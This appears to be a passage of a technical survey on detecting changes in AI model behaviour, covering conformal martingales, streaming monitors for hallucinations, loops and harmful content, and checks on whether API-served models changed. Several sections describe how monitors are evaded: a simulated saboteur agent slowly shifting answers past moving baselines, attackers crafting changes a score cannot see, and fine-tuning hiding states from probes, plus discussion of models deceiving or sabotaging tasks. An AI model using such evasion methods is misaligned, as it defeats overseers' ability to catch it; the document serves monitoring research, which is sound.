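1. Rank each new score among all the scores so far, break ties at random, and express the rank as a number p between 0 and 1.
2. Bet that the ranks are not evenly spread. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on high ranks, −1 for a bet on low ranks, and 0 for no bet. The gambler starts with a third of the money on each option and evens out 1% of the total at every step.
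3. Raise an alarm when the wealth passes a threshold.

The bets are fair if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally likely. Each new score is then equally likely to take any rank, whatever the distribution of scores. By Ville's result, a threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the incoming data to red wines. When the scores were a neural network's prediction errors, the median detection delay was 55 red wines. With a different model and scores that used the size of each error but not its direction, the median delay was 720. A score that measured how far each wine's properties were from those of the training wines detected the switch after 29, but it would also detect any other change in the inputs, including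 a harmless one.

The standard bets don't suit rare flags. A flag can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, and the random ranks of unflagged replies reduce it on average. If the assistant's flag rate rose from 1% to 2%, a bet on high ranks would shrink the wealth by about 4% per reply in the long run. The operator would need bets that concentrate on the top few percent of ranks.

A conformal martingale, like the gambler's single bet, reacts slowly after a long normal period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard version's delay can grow in proportion to the number of normal observations before the change. In versions that limit the average run length, the delay can grow with the square root of that length. Their own version starts new bets at every observation, as an e-detector does, and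 its delay grows only with the logarithm. In a simulation with the same scores and bets, it detected the change up to about 350 times faster. The theory assumes independent observations.

Correlation is a problem for all methods that rely on exchangeability, because a stream in which flags come in bursts is not exchangeable even if the model never changes. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) designs tests to detect this dependence between successive observations. An operator who wants to detect changes in the model instead can use one score per user or conversation, so that a burst of flags from one user doesn't count as a change.

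The choice of score can also hide a large shift. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated input-outcome pairs and scored how probable each outcome was given its input. When the averages moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the gambler's wealth passed 10²⁵⁵. When they moved much further, to (20, 10), the wealth fell, because that shift left the relation between input and outcome intact. Predictions stayed as accurate as before, so a monitor of the model would be right not to raise an alarm. But an attacker who knows the score might be able to design a harmful change that does not affect it.

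### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that it adapts to mild changes in the inputs. It runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's prediction errors. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. It then weights each old observation by that estimate when ranking a new error.

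In the assistant's case, a rise in security questions from 10% to 30% would triple the weight of each old security question and multiply the weight of every other old question by 0.78. The reweighted history has a flag rate of 2%, so a new rate of 2% no longer counts as evidence against the model.

The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Input martingale | Error martingale | Likely cause |
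|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | Mild shift in the inputs, no alarm |
| Rises | Raises an alarm | Inputs too different to adapt to |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on neural networks for tabular data and image classification. In tests on medical-spending data with a harmless shift after 500 observations, the unweighted martingale, averaged over 200 runs, raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. On images, WATCH did not raise an alarm for slight brightness changes that set off the unweighted version, but it did when the changes were severe and affected 70% of the images.

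When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect it on three datasets, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An existing method that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true outcome needed 537, 603 and 803. The unweighted martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting caused no noticeable delay. Under a looser guarantee, an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm, WATCH's advantage over tracking misses was smaller, and on one dataset it disappeared.

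The method requires the correct outcome soon after each prediction, which is often unavailable for a chatbot's replies. The guarantee also requires the estimated weights to be right. In a later version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues corrected their proof by adding the condition that new observations may depend on which earlier observations occurred, but not on their order. A conversation in which each prompt responds to the last reply doesn't meet that condition.

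### Agents that learn

WATCH adapts to new inputs, but an agent that learns should also change its answers. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents, based on GPT-4o-mini, that asked each other questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those 10, so the group needed continual learning to work properly.

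At each step, the monitor sent every agent the same questions and combined their answers into one number. With control limits calculated from steps 100 to 300 and then held fixed, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. With limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within them.

The moving limits also hid sabotage. Helm and colleagues made one agent give a planted answer with a probability that rose to 75%. The chart clearly detected the rise when it took 10 steps. But when it was spread over 800 steps, the limits moved with the group's behaviour and the chart rarely raised an alarm, while the other agents' accuracy declined and did not recover. In a larger simulation without language models, 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents spread the planted answer to 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than it did without saboteurs.

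If a baseline covers the latest w observations, it contains only shifted data once w observations have passed after a lasting shift. The alarm rate then returns to its normal level even though the behaviour is still shifted. Helm and colleagues note that a CUSUM with the same moving baseline has the same weakness, because it can add up only the evidence that arrives before shifted data fills the baseline.

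### How fast should the baseline update?

Suppose the assistant's flag rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, and the operator compares each day's 12,000 replies with the average of the previous week. The expected gap is 0.04 points, less than half the standard deviation of a daily rate, so the comparison almost never raises an alarm, even though the flag rate doubles in 100 days. A chart that kept the original 1% baseline, with limits of three standard deviations, would raise an alarm within about four weeks, but it would also raise one after any lasting, harmless change in the users.

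Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and still catch every adversary. They suggest running different kinds of chart together, because a saboteur would then have to evade all of them. By the same reasoning, the assistant's operator could use a weekly baseline to detect sudden changes and the original baseline to detect slow ones. Each would need a higher threshold to allow for the extra test.

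The operator can also let only part of the baseline update automatically. The expected mix of requests can follow traffic, while the expected flag rate for each type of request changes only after someone has reviewed a sample of replies and found the new behaviour acceptable. Evidence of slow deterioration then keeps accumulating against the old rates, without harmless shifts in the mix adding to it. For agents that learn, reviewers have to approve new baselines regularly, because the monitor may flag legitimate learning as a fault until the next review.

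## How soon can a monitor react while a response is being written?

So far, the assistant's operator has scored each reply once, after the model finished it. A monitor that scores every token could stop a bad reply partway through. The trade-off between delay and false alarms is the same, but the monitor has far less data. A reply of 120 tokens provides at most 120 observations, and the failure may last for only a dozen of them.

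### Catching a hallucination as it begins

Itkin measured this delay on RAGTruth, a collection of language-model replies in which people marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 replies, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination. In the training data, the token after a hallucinated one is also hallucinated 90.7% of the time, so a hallucination lasts about 11 tokens on average.

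The detectors receive 33 features for each token, drawn from the text statistics, support checks and token probabilities that Itkin's method uses, and compute a score for how likely the token is to be hallucinated. Itkin compared several scoring methods. A linear model and a nonlinear one (a set of decision trees) score each token separately, while a recurrent network also carries a memory of earlier tokens. Itkin used the network's score in two ways, comparing it directly with a threshold and adding it up in a CUSUM.

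To make the comparison fair, Itkin set every threshold to give one false alarm per 100 tokens of hallucination-free text.

| Detector | Average delay for the hallucinations it caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on the score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
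| Theoretical minimum (Lorden's bound) | 1.3 tokens | |

The recurrent CUSUM is the fastest detector in the table but catches the fewest hallucinations, 24 of every 100 compared with 40 for the nonlinear model. Some of the extra hallucinations the nonlinear model catches may be hard cases that take longer to detect, which would raise its average delay. The delays alone therefore don't show which detector is better.

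Even the fastest detector usually raises an alarm only after the reader has seen the whole false claim, because most hallucinations are short. If each hallucinated token has a 90.7% chance of being followed by another, only about a third of hallucinations are still going 11 tokens after they start.

### Misses and early alarms

Itkin also calculated an average delay that includes the misses. A miss has no alarm time, so Itkin set its delay to the number of tokens left in the reply after the onset, which is the longest the delay could have been. This raised the average to between 56 and 66 tokens.

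A made-up example shows why the figure rises so much. Suppose a detector catches 24 out of 100 hallucinations after 11.5 tokens each, and the other 76 replies continue for an average of 75 tokens after the onset. The overall average is then about 60 tokens. The misses account for almost all of that average, so speeding up the successful detections would hardly change it.

Some of these misses are replies in which the detector raised an alarm before the hallucination began. Itkin counts them as misses because the monitor would already have stopped. This must happen often at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens. If false alarms are independent, a reply whose hallucination begins at token 60 has a 45% chance of a false alarm before then.

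This probably explains why the recurrent CUSUM's recall rose from 19% at one false alarm per 50 tokens to 32% at one per 200, even though a stricter threshold normally lowers recall. The delay for the hallucinations it caught also rose, from 9.0 to 13.3 tokens.

### Why the delay is so far above the minimum

Lorden's bound implies that a monitor limited to one false alarm per 100 tokens needs log 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence to detect a change. Itkin estimates that the 33 features together supply about 3.5 nats per token, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of the divergence is 2.8 nats, which raises the minimum to 1.6 tokens. The bound is therefore approximate, but the recurrent CUSUM is several times slower than either figure.

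Most of the gap arises because the detector reduces 33 features to one score. The recurrent network's score provides only 0.78 nats per token, so the expected delay is 4.6 / 0.78 = 5.9 tokens, or 4.5 times the minimum.

For scores that roughly follow a normal distribution, the evidence per token is approximately

2m² / σ²

Here m is half the gap between the average scores of hallucinated and faithful tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on faithful tokens. For the recurrent network, m is 0.82 and σ is 1.25, which gives 0.86 nats, close to the measured 0.78.

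The formula also shows why rescaling the score can't help. Doubling every score doubles both m and σ, leaving their ratio unchanged. The evidence appears to accumulate twice as fast, but the operator has to double the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate. Itkin tried a correction that could stretch some parts of the scale more than others, and it raised the evidence per token by only 12%.

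Adding more features didn't help either. Itkin had the generating model answer each question five more times and measured how far these answers contradicted the original. The contradictions added an estimated 0.83 nats per token to the features, but a retrained detector was no faster. One reason may be that hallucinated and faithful tokens differ mainly in the spread of their features. A score that adds up evidence of this kind mostly uses differences in the average, which are worth only 0.40 nats in the raw features.

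The rest of the gap, from 5.9 tokens to the measured 11.5, exists because the formula assumes independent scores. The recurrent network's scores on neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.94, and Itkin measured a correlation time of 22 tokens. Over a long stretch of text, every 22 tokens provide about as much information as one independent score, so a 120-token reply provides the equivalent of only five or six. The standard correction for correlated data predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long because the correction applies to evidence that builds up over many correlation times, and the detector usually raises its alarm within one.

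Itkin measured separately how much better scoring and better accumulation reduced the delay. Replacing the linear model with the nonlinear one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, from 30.8 to 17.9. Adding up the nonlinear model's scores in a CUSUM cut another 4.5 tokens. Switching to the recurrent network cut 1.9 more, which could be chance. These figures cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught, but they suggest that a developer should improve the score before the rule that adds it up.

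### From a rate per token to a rate per reply

One false alarm per 100 tokens is a useful rate for comparing detectors, but it would interrupt about 70% of faultless 120-token replies. To interrupt only 1% of them, the operator needs a false-alarm rate per token, a, that satisfies (1 − a)¹²⁰ = 0.99 if false alarms are independent, which gives a ≈ 0.0084%. Dividing 1% by 120 gives almost the same rate and keeps interruptions at or below 1% even if the scores are correlated. Correlation makes false alarms cluster in the same replies, so the operator can usually allow a slightly higher rate per token.

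The monitor must therefore average one false alarm per 12,000 tokens instead of one per 100. This raises the evidence required from 4.6 to 9.4 nats, so at 0.78 nats per token the expected delay doubles from 5.9 to 12 tokens. Itkin reports no results for rates below one false alarm per 200 tokens, but if the real delay were again about twice the formula's estimate, the alarm would come after about 24 tokens, twice the length of an average hallucination.

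Longer replies need an even lower rate per token, but this adds little delay. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the rate has to fall to 0.001%, which requires 2.1 more nats, or about 3 more tokens.

An operator can avoid these calculations by setting the threshold from the highest scores in a large set of faultless replies, as E-valuator does for agent runs.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

The generating model's internal activity might provide better scores. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, used it to monitor for a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its token limit.

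The researchers generated 10 replies to each of 3,630 prompts with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Replies could be up to 4,096 tokens long. Between 3% and 9% of the replies in the main test set ended in a loop. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked where each loop began, and people checked its work on the test replies.

The monitors were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's internal activity at one layer. A basic probe adds almost no computation. An adapted probe also fine-tunes the layers below it, so every token needs a second pass through those layers.

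A probe could classify a finished reply as looping or healthy, detect a loop that has already begun, or warn that one is about to begin. Only a warning lets the operator stop or redirect the model before the loop starts.

De Negri and colleagues designed the PREWARN evaluation protocol to measure each job separately. It first sets the threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy replies trigger an alarm at any point. It then runs the monitor on the test replies and compares each alarm with the onset. Unlike Itkin's method, it gives credit for alarms before the onset. To avoid rewarding lucky false alarms, it also reports how often a monitor that flagged tokens at random would have raised an alarm before the onset.

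The usual measure of a classifier is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing reply scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On Apertus, De Negri and colleagues compared three probes with a rule that flags the last token of any reply that reaches the token limit. All four had an AUROC of at least 0.998, although the rule can't act until the loop has used up all the remaining tokens.

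The probes also differed in the 256 tokens before a loop, where the adapted probe flagged more than three times as many tokens as either basic probe. However, one of the basic probes had the best AUROC. The AUROC misses such differences because it uses only the highest score in each reply, wherever that score occurs.

The table shows when the first alarm came, and includes only the loops that raised one. Nearly all loops did at the 5% and 10% limits, and 85% to 98% did at the 1% limit.

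| Model and probe | Median first alarm, 1% of healthy replies flagged | Median first alarm, 5% flagged | Median first alarm, 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, basic | 38 tokens after onset | 172 before | 253 before |
| Apertus, adapted | 44 after | 232 before | 369 before |
| Llama, basic | 250 after | 137 before | 368 before |
| Llama, adapted | 414 after | 182 before | 411 before |
| Mistral, basic | 300 after | 108 after | 57 after |
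| Mistral, adapted | 140 after | 44 after | 40 before |

At the 5% limit, the median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and Llama, but after it began on Mistral. On Apertus, the basic probe's first alarm gave advance warning of 66% of the loops it caught, compared with 25% for random flags. The corresponding figures were 59% and 34% on Llama, and 26% and 17% on Mistral.

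The false-alarm limit matters as much as the choice of probe. At a 1% limit, every median alarm came after the onset, so a monitor that warns of loops at a looser limit may only detect them after they start. About 32 of every 1,000 Apertus replies loop. At the 5% limit, the basic probe raises about 54 false alarms on the other replies, so most of its alarms are false. At the 1% limit, it raises about 14 false alarms.

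At 50 tokens a second, 172 tokens take about three and a half seconds to generate. This is enough time for software to stop or restart the reply, but not for a person to look at it.

Some of the early warning may come from reply length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy reply would have ended, so a probe can gain by treating longer replies as more likely to loop. On programming and medical prompts that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, the basic probe's warning rate fell from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. Only 0.3% of healthy replies to these prompts raised an alarm, so the threshold was in effect much stricter than intended, which may account for part of the fall.

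Monitors that read only the text did worse. At the 5% limit, the median alarms for two measures of how much recent text repeats earlier text came 148 to 301 tokens after the onset. The onset is the first token of the first cycle, and the text contains no repetition until that cycle is complete. A monitor needs some other sign of trouble to raise an alarm before then.

### Stopping harmful content

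Several research groups have built classifiers that check a reply as the model writes it and stop it if it becomes harmful. The groups measure speed in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, report that their classifier reads an average of 18% of a harmful reply before stopping it, and catches more than 80% of harmful replies within the first 30% of their tokens. The harmful replies in their dataset average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Calculating the detection delay would also require knowing where the harmful part began. Stopping at 75 words is late if the harm starts in the first sentence, but prevents it if the harm would have started halfway through.

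Qwen3Guard-Stream labels every token as safe, unsafe or controversial. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful replies. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the classifier caught about 67% of those within 128 tokens.

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, StreamGuard, to predict harm before it appears. To create the training data, they had four language models write four continuations of each partial reply, then averaged the harm scores that a safety model gave those continuations. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high score because most of its continuations would contain them.

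StreamGuard was tested on the same 813 replies, and an alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The largest version raised the alarm on time for 92.6% of the replies, raised it late for 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. The corresponding version of Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Both raised false alarms on about 4.5% of a set of harmless replies chosen to resemble harmful ones.

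These results look much better than Itkin's, partly because the task is easier. In 91% of the test replies, the first sentence is already unsafe. A classifier that tends to flag text from the start therefore does well, and there is little harmless text before the unsafe part in which it could raise a false alarm. The user's request is also often a strong clue.

The thresholds were not set to a fixed false-alarm rate either. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) tested three monitors on the 813 replies after setting each threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of a separate set of safe replies. All three monitored a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. SingProbe reads the generating model's internal activity. ToRA, the paper's own method, runs an adapted copy of the model's upper layers alongside the original and shares most of the computation.

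| Monitor | Caught, 5% limit | Median delay, 5% limit | Caught, 1% limit | Median delay, 1% limit | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (smallest version) | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens | 84–89% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens | 3–4% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens | 1–2% |

Tightening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% raised the share of harmful replies that Qwen3Guard-Stream missed from 15% to 39%, and more than doubled its detection delay. Kavumba and colleagues found that the same version missed only 9.6% at its default setting, so the default presumably allows more false alarms than either limit. On safe replies from another test set, the thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave actual rates of 8.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8.3% for ToRA and 4.8% for SingProbe.

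Zibakhsh and colleagues also found, as De Negri and colleagues did for loops, that a monitor can classify whole replies accurately but time its detections poorly. When they trained ToRA only on labels for complete replies, it caught 20% of harmful replies during writing at the 5% limit. Adding labels at 128 points within each reply raised this to 84% but hardly changed its accuracy on whole replies. In a smaller trial without labels for where the harm began, ToRA caught 85% but took a median of 25 tokens instead of 5.

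A delay of 5 to 17 tokens doesn't have to expose the reader to any harmful text if the service holds back the latest tokens until the monitor has checked them. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks text in chunks of about ten tokens, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for 16 checks in a row would add 576 milliseconds to a reply, but running each check while the model writes the next chunk adds only 36. The service has to hold back at least as many tokens as the detection delay, and doing so doesn't help with harmful replies that the monitor misses.

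### Does waiting for more flags help?

Many monitors raise an alarm only after flagging more than one token, since a single flag may be a fluke. Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard require two flagged tokens in a row, while Li and colleagues' classifier requires k anywhere in the reply. As they raised k towards 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from 99% to 91%. About 44% of the replies in their dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that false alarms fell from roughly 15% of harmless replies to 1.5%.

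But the operator could also have reduced false alarms by raising the threshold, so the fair test is whether waiting for several flagged tokens in a row gives earlier alarms at the same false-alarm rate. De Negri and colleagues ran this test on their loop monitors. They required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, lowering the threshold each time so that 5% of healthy replies still raised an alarm.

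Lower thresholds did not make the alarms come earlier. On Mistral, the basic probe's median alarm moved from 108 tokens after the onset to 110 and then 114, and the adapted probe's moved from 44 to 48 and then 80. The probes flagged more of the text before a loop at the lower thresholds. On Llama, for example, one adapted probe flagged 68% of the last 256 tokens instead of 49%. However, many of these flags came before the run was long enough to count.

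A second flag adds so little because false flags on neighbouring tokens are correlated. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of tokens. If false flags were independent, two given neighbouring tokens would both be wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the time. If a false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, this rises to 0.9%, and requiring two flags removes hardly any false alarms. A CUSUM also accumulates evidence over several tokens, but it uses how high each score is, while a run of flags shows only whether each score passed the threshold. Even so, the CUSUM in Itkin's experiment saved only 4.5 tokens.

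### How far this applies to deliberate misbehaviour

None of these experiments measured how quickly a monitor detects a model that is deceiving its user or sabotaging a task. The harmful-content results come closest, because the monitor looks for text that someone might want the model to hide. But the models in those tests were mostly complying with harmful requests, and the harm was usually plain from the first sentence.

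A deliberately harmful act may give the monitor fewer tokens to examine. A loop can continue for thousands of tokens, which is why the probes eventually caught almost every loop at the 5% limit, but a command that deletes a backup may be ten tokens long. A detection delay of 11 tokens is then too long for a monitor that acts only on partial text, though a system that checks each complete command before running it can still prevent the damage.

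The scores may also fail to detect deception. Itkin's features include the probabilities the generating model assigned to its own words, which can reveal that it is guessing. A model that has the correct information but states something else may show no such uncertainty. Its internal activity might still reveal the deception, and researchers have trained probes to recognise deceptive replies. However, De Negri and colleagues note that such tests score whole replies, and that fine-tuning can change a model's internal activity enough to hide a harmful state from a probe.

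Measuring a delay in tokens requires a clear onset, which some failures lack. People can mark the first false word of a hallucination or the first token of a loop. But a misleading report may contain only true sentences and deceive by what it leaves out, and the model may have decided to mislead before it wrote the first word.

Where deliberate misbehaviour has a recognisable start, such as the first step of an unauthorised file transfer, researchers could measure it the same way as loops, because PREWARN needs only a score for each token, marked onsets and a false-alarm limit. Collecting enough realistic examples is harder, because models rarely misbehave deliberately in ordinary use and staged examples may not resemble real misbehaviour.

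## How long does it take to notice that a deployed model has changed?

The monitors described so far mostly run inside the company that operates the model. Customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests, and they see only its answers. The provider can replace or compress the model, or edit the hidden instructions it receives, without changing its name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o under the same name, and users found the new version too agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*).

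Customers can check whether a deployed model has changed by sending it the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the new answers with earlier ones. The detection delay depends on how often they send the prompts, how many answers a comparison needs, and how much the answers vary when the model has not changed.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so identical requests should get identical answers, although in practice the answers often differ.

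The main reason is server load, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round the result of each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects this order. The same prompt can therefore lead to slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

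Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company made the order of additions independent of server load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42.

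Providers also spread requests over different hardware and software. OpenAI attaches an identifier to some answers to indicate which configuration produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 69,600 times over two months, divided equally among six OpenAI model names, and collected the identifiers. They received between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each name, and the most common one never accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. This was also true of model versions that OpenAI labels with a fixed date. A customer who treated every new identifier as a change in the model would get constant alarms.

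### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether two sets of answers differ by more than ordinary variation, and it doesn't require a model of that variation. Suppose a customer records the logarithm of the probability of one particular token, three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday:

- Monday: −1.02, −1.00, −0.98
- Tuesday: −1.12, −1.10, −1.08

The two averages differ by 0.10. If nothing changed overnight, any three of the six numbers could equally well have been Monday's. There are 20 ways to choose those three, and only the actual split and the same split with the days swapped give a gap as large as 0.10. The p-value, the probability of such a gap when nothing has changed, is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

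Three answers a day are therefore too few for strong evidence, even when the two days' answers don't overlap. With ten answers a day there are 184,756 possible splits, and no overlap would give a p-value of about one in 92,000. For larger samples, the software tries a few thousand random splits instead of all of them.

The test works with any measure of the difference between two sets of answers, but it assumes that the answers are exchangeable. If the customer collects all of Monday's answers in one busy minute and all of Tuesday's in one quiet minute, server load alone can produce a low p-value. Spreading the requests over the day reduces this risk.

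### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor, the system that sends 800 short requests every few hours, uses a permutation test at each check. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the vectors for the baseline answers and those for the new ones:

2 × (average distance between a baseline answer and a new answer) − (average distance between two baseline answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

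The energy distance for a prompt is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution. The system adds up the energy distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to turn the total into a p-value. It then combines the p-values from successive checks using e-process methods.

Every check uses the same baseline round. If that round happened to be slightly unusual, all later rounds will differ from it a little, and false evidence of a change can build up. The usual guarantee for e-processes requires each new p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover this case.

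Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they hosted themselves, checking it every hour. They made five types of change, one at a time: a different model family, a newer version of the same model, different software for running the model, a compressed version with less precise weights, and a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7. The system detected the first four types at the next check. The temperature change took 18 checks, or 18 hours. With a check every four hours, that would be three days. Each change caused only one alarm.

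The system also monitored several companies that served the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's service triggered an alarm, while the service run by Moonshot, which created the model, triggered none. In December the system recorded a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

### Log-probability tracking

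A few words of output contain much less information than the probabilities the model chose them from. Some APIs return the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with each answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to detect changes with very short requests. The monitor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It averages each candidate token's log-probability separately over an old and a new set of requests, then averages the absolute differences between the two across all the tokens. A permutation test can then show whether this average difference is larger than chance would produce.

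To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models by training them further on a few examples, removing some of their weights, or adding random noise to the weights. Using ten answers from each version, the method distinguished altered from original models with an AUROC of 0.915 (guessing would score 0.5). It could detect a single training step on one example.

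One alternative to log-probability tracking scores the model on 100 algebra questions, and had an AUROC of 0.878. Another compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts, and had an AUROC of 0.670. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $332 a year with the algebra questions, $146 with the 50-token answers, and $0.14 with log-probability tracking. These costs cover one new answer per prompt each hour, with the monitor reusing earlier answers in each comparison.

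The low cost allowed the researchers to monitor 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared an endpoint's latest 24 answers with the 24 before those. They had no record of real changes to set a threshold from, so they chose a very strict one. The difference had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

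After a change, new answers gradually fill the later window, so the difference between the windows grows steadily and peaks after 24 hours. A change that shifts log-probabilities by 2 on average would push the difference past 1.0 after about 12 hours, while a shift only just above 1.0 would need the full day. After 48 hours both windows contain only new answers, so the monitor can no longer detect a change it has missed, as with any moving baseline.

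The strict threshold also made the live monitor much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. A shift of 1.0 means that a typical candidate token became 2.7 times more or less probable, and a single training step is unlikely to have an effect that large.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was highest for Fireworks, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, and they found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

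### Prompts on the edge between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that uses few tokens and is designed for endpoints that don't return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the answer.

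When two tokens are tied as the most likely output for a prompt, tiny rounding differences determine which one the model outputs at temperature zero, so repeated requests give a mixture of both. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and from then on the model outputs the same token every time. For most other prompts, one token is clearly ahead, so a small change to the model has no visible effect.

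The monitor finds such prompts by sending many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This worked on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on up to 78% with a longer search. The monitor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to establish a baseline. For each later check, it sends five prompts three times each.

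In the ideal case, each prompt splits evenly between two tokens. While the model is unchanged, all three answers to a prompt match a quarter of the time, so they match for all five prompts in only one check out of 1,024. After a change that breaks all the ties, they match for all five at every check. An operator who raised an alarm whenever this happened would detect the change at the next check, but hourly checks would cause eight or nine false alarms a year.

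In tests on altered versions of nine open models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The next best method that uses only text had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the only change to a model was a single training step, B3IT's AUROC was 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues also used B3IT on 53 commercial endpoints, checking once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the score stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four days. This rule protects against false alarms but delays detection by at least four days. They found changes on eight endpoints. One change matched an announcement by the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a model twice that size.

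### Comparing delay, cost and sensitivity

The table compares the three monitors. Leshin and colleagues give no cost for Stability Monitor, so the table shows a minimum cost, assuming 800 requests per check at the price of the one-token requests that the other two methods send.

| | Stability Monitor | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per check | 800 | 1 | 15 |
| Delay | Next check for most changes, 18 checks for the temperature change | Up to about 24 hourly checks | At least 4 daily checks in the live test |
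| Smallest change detected in tests | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | One training step | One training step |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks | At least $110 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Requirement | Text answers | Log-probabilities | Prompts with tied answers |

The results on small changes can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers tested different changes. Log-probability tracking could not detect the temperature change, because it uses probabilities from before the temperature setting takes effect. Leshin and colleagues did not test small amounts of extra training. Chauvin and colleagues found that changes made with LoRA, a common low-cost training method, were hard to detect with every method they tested. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

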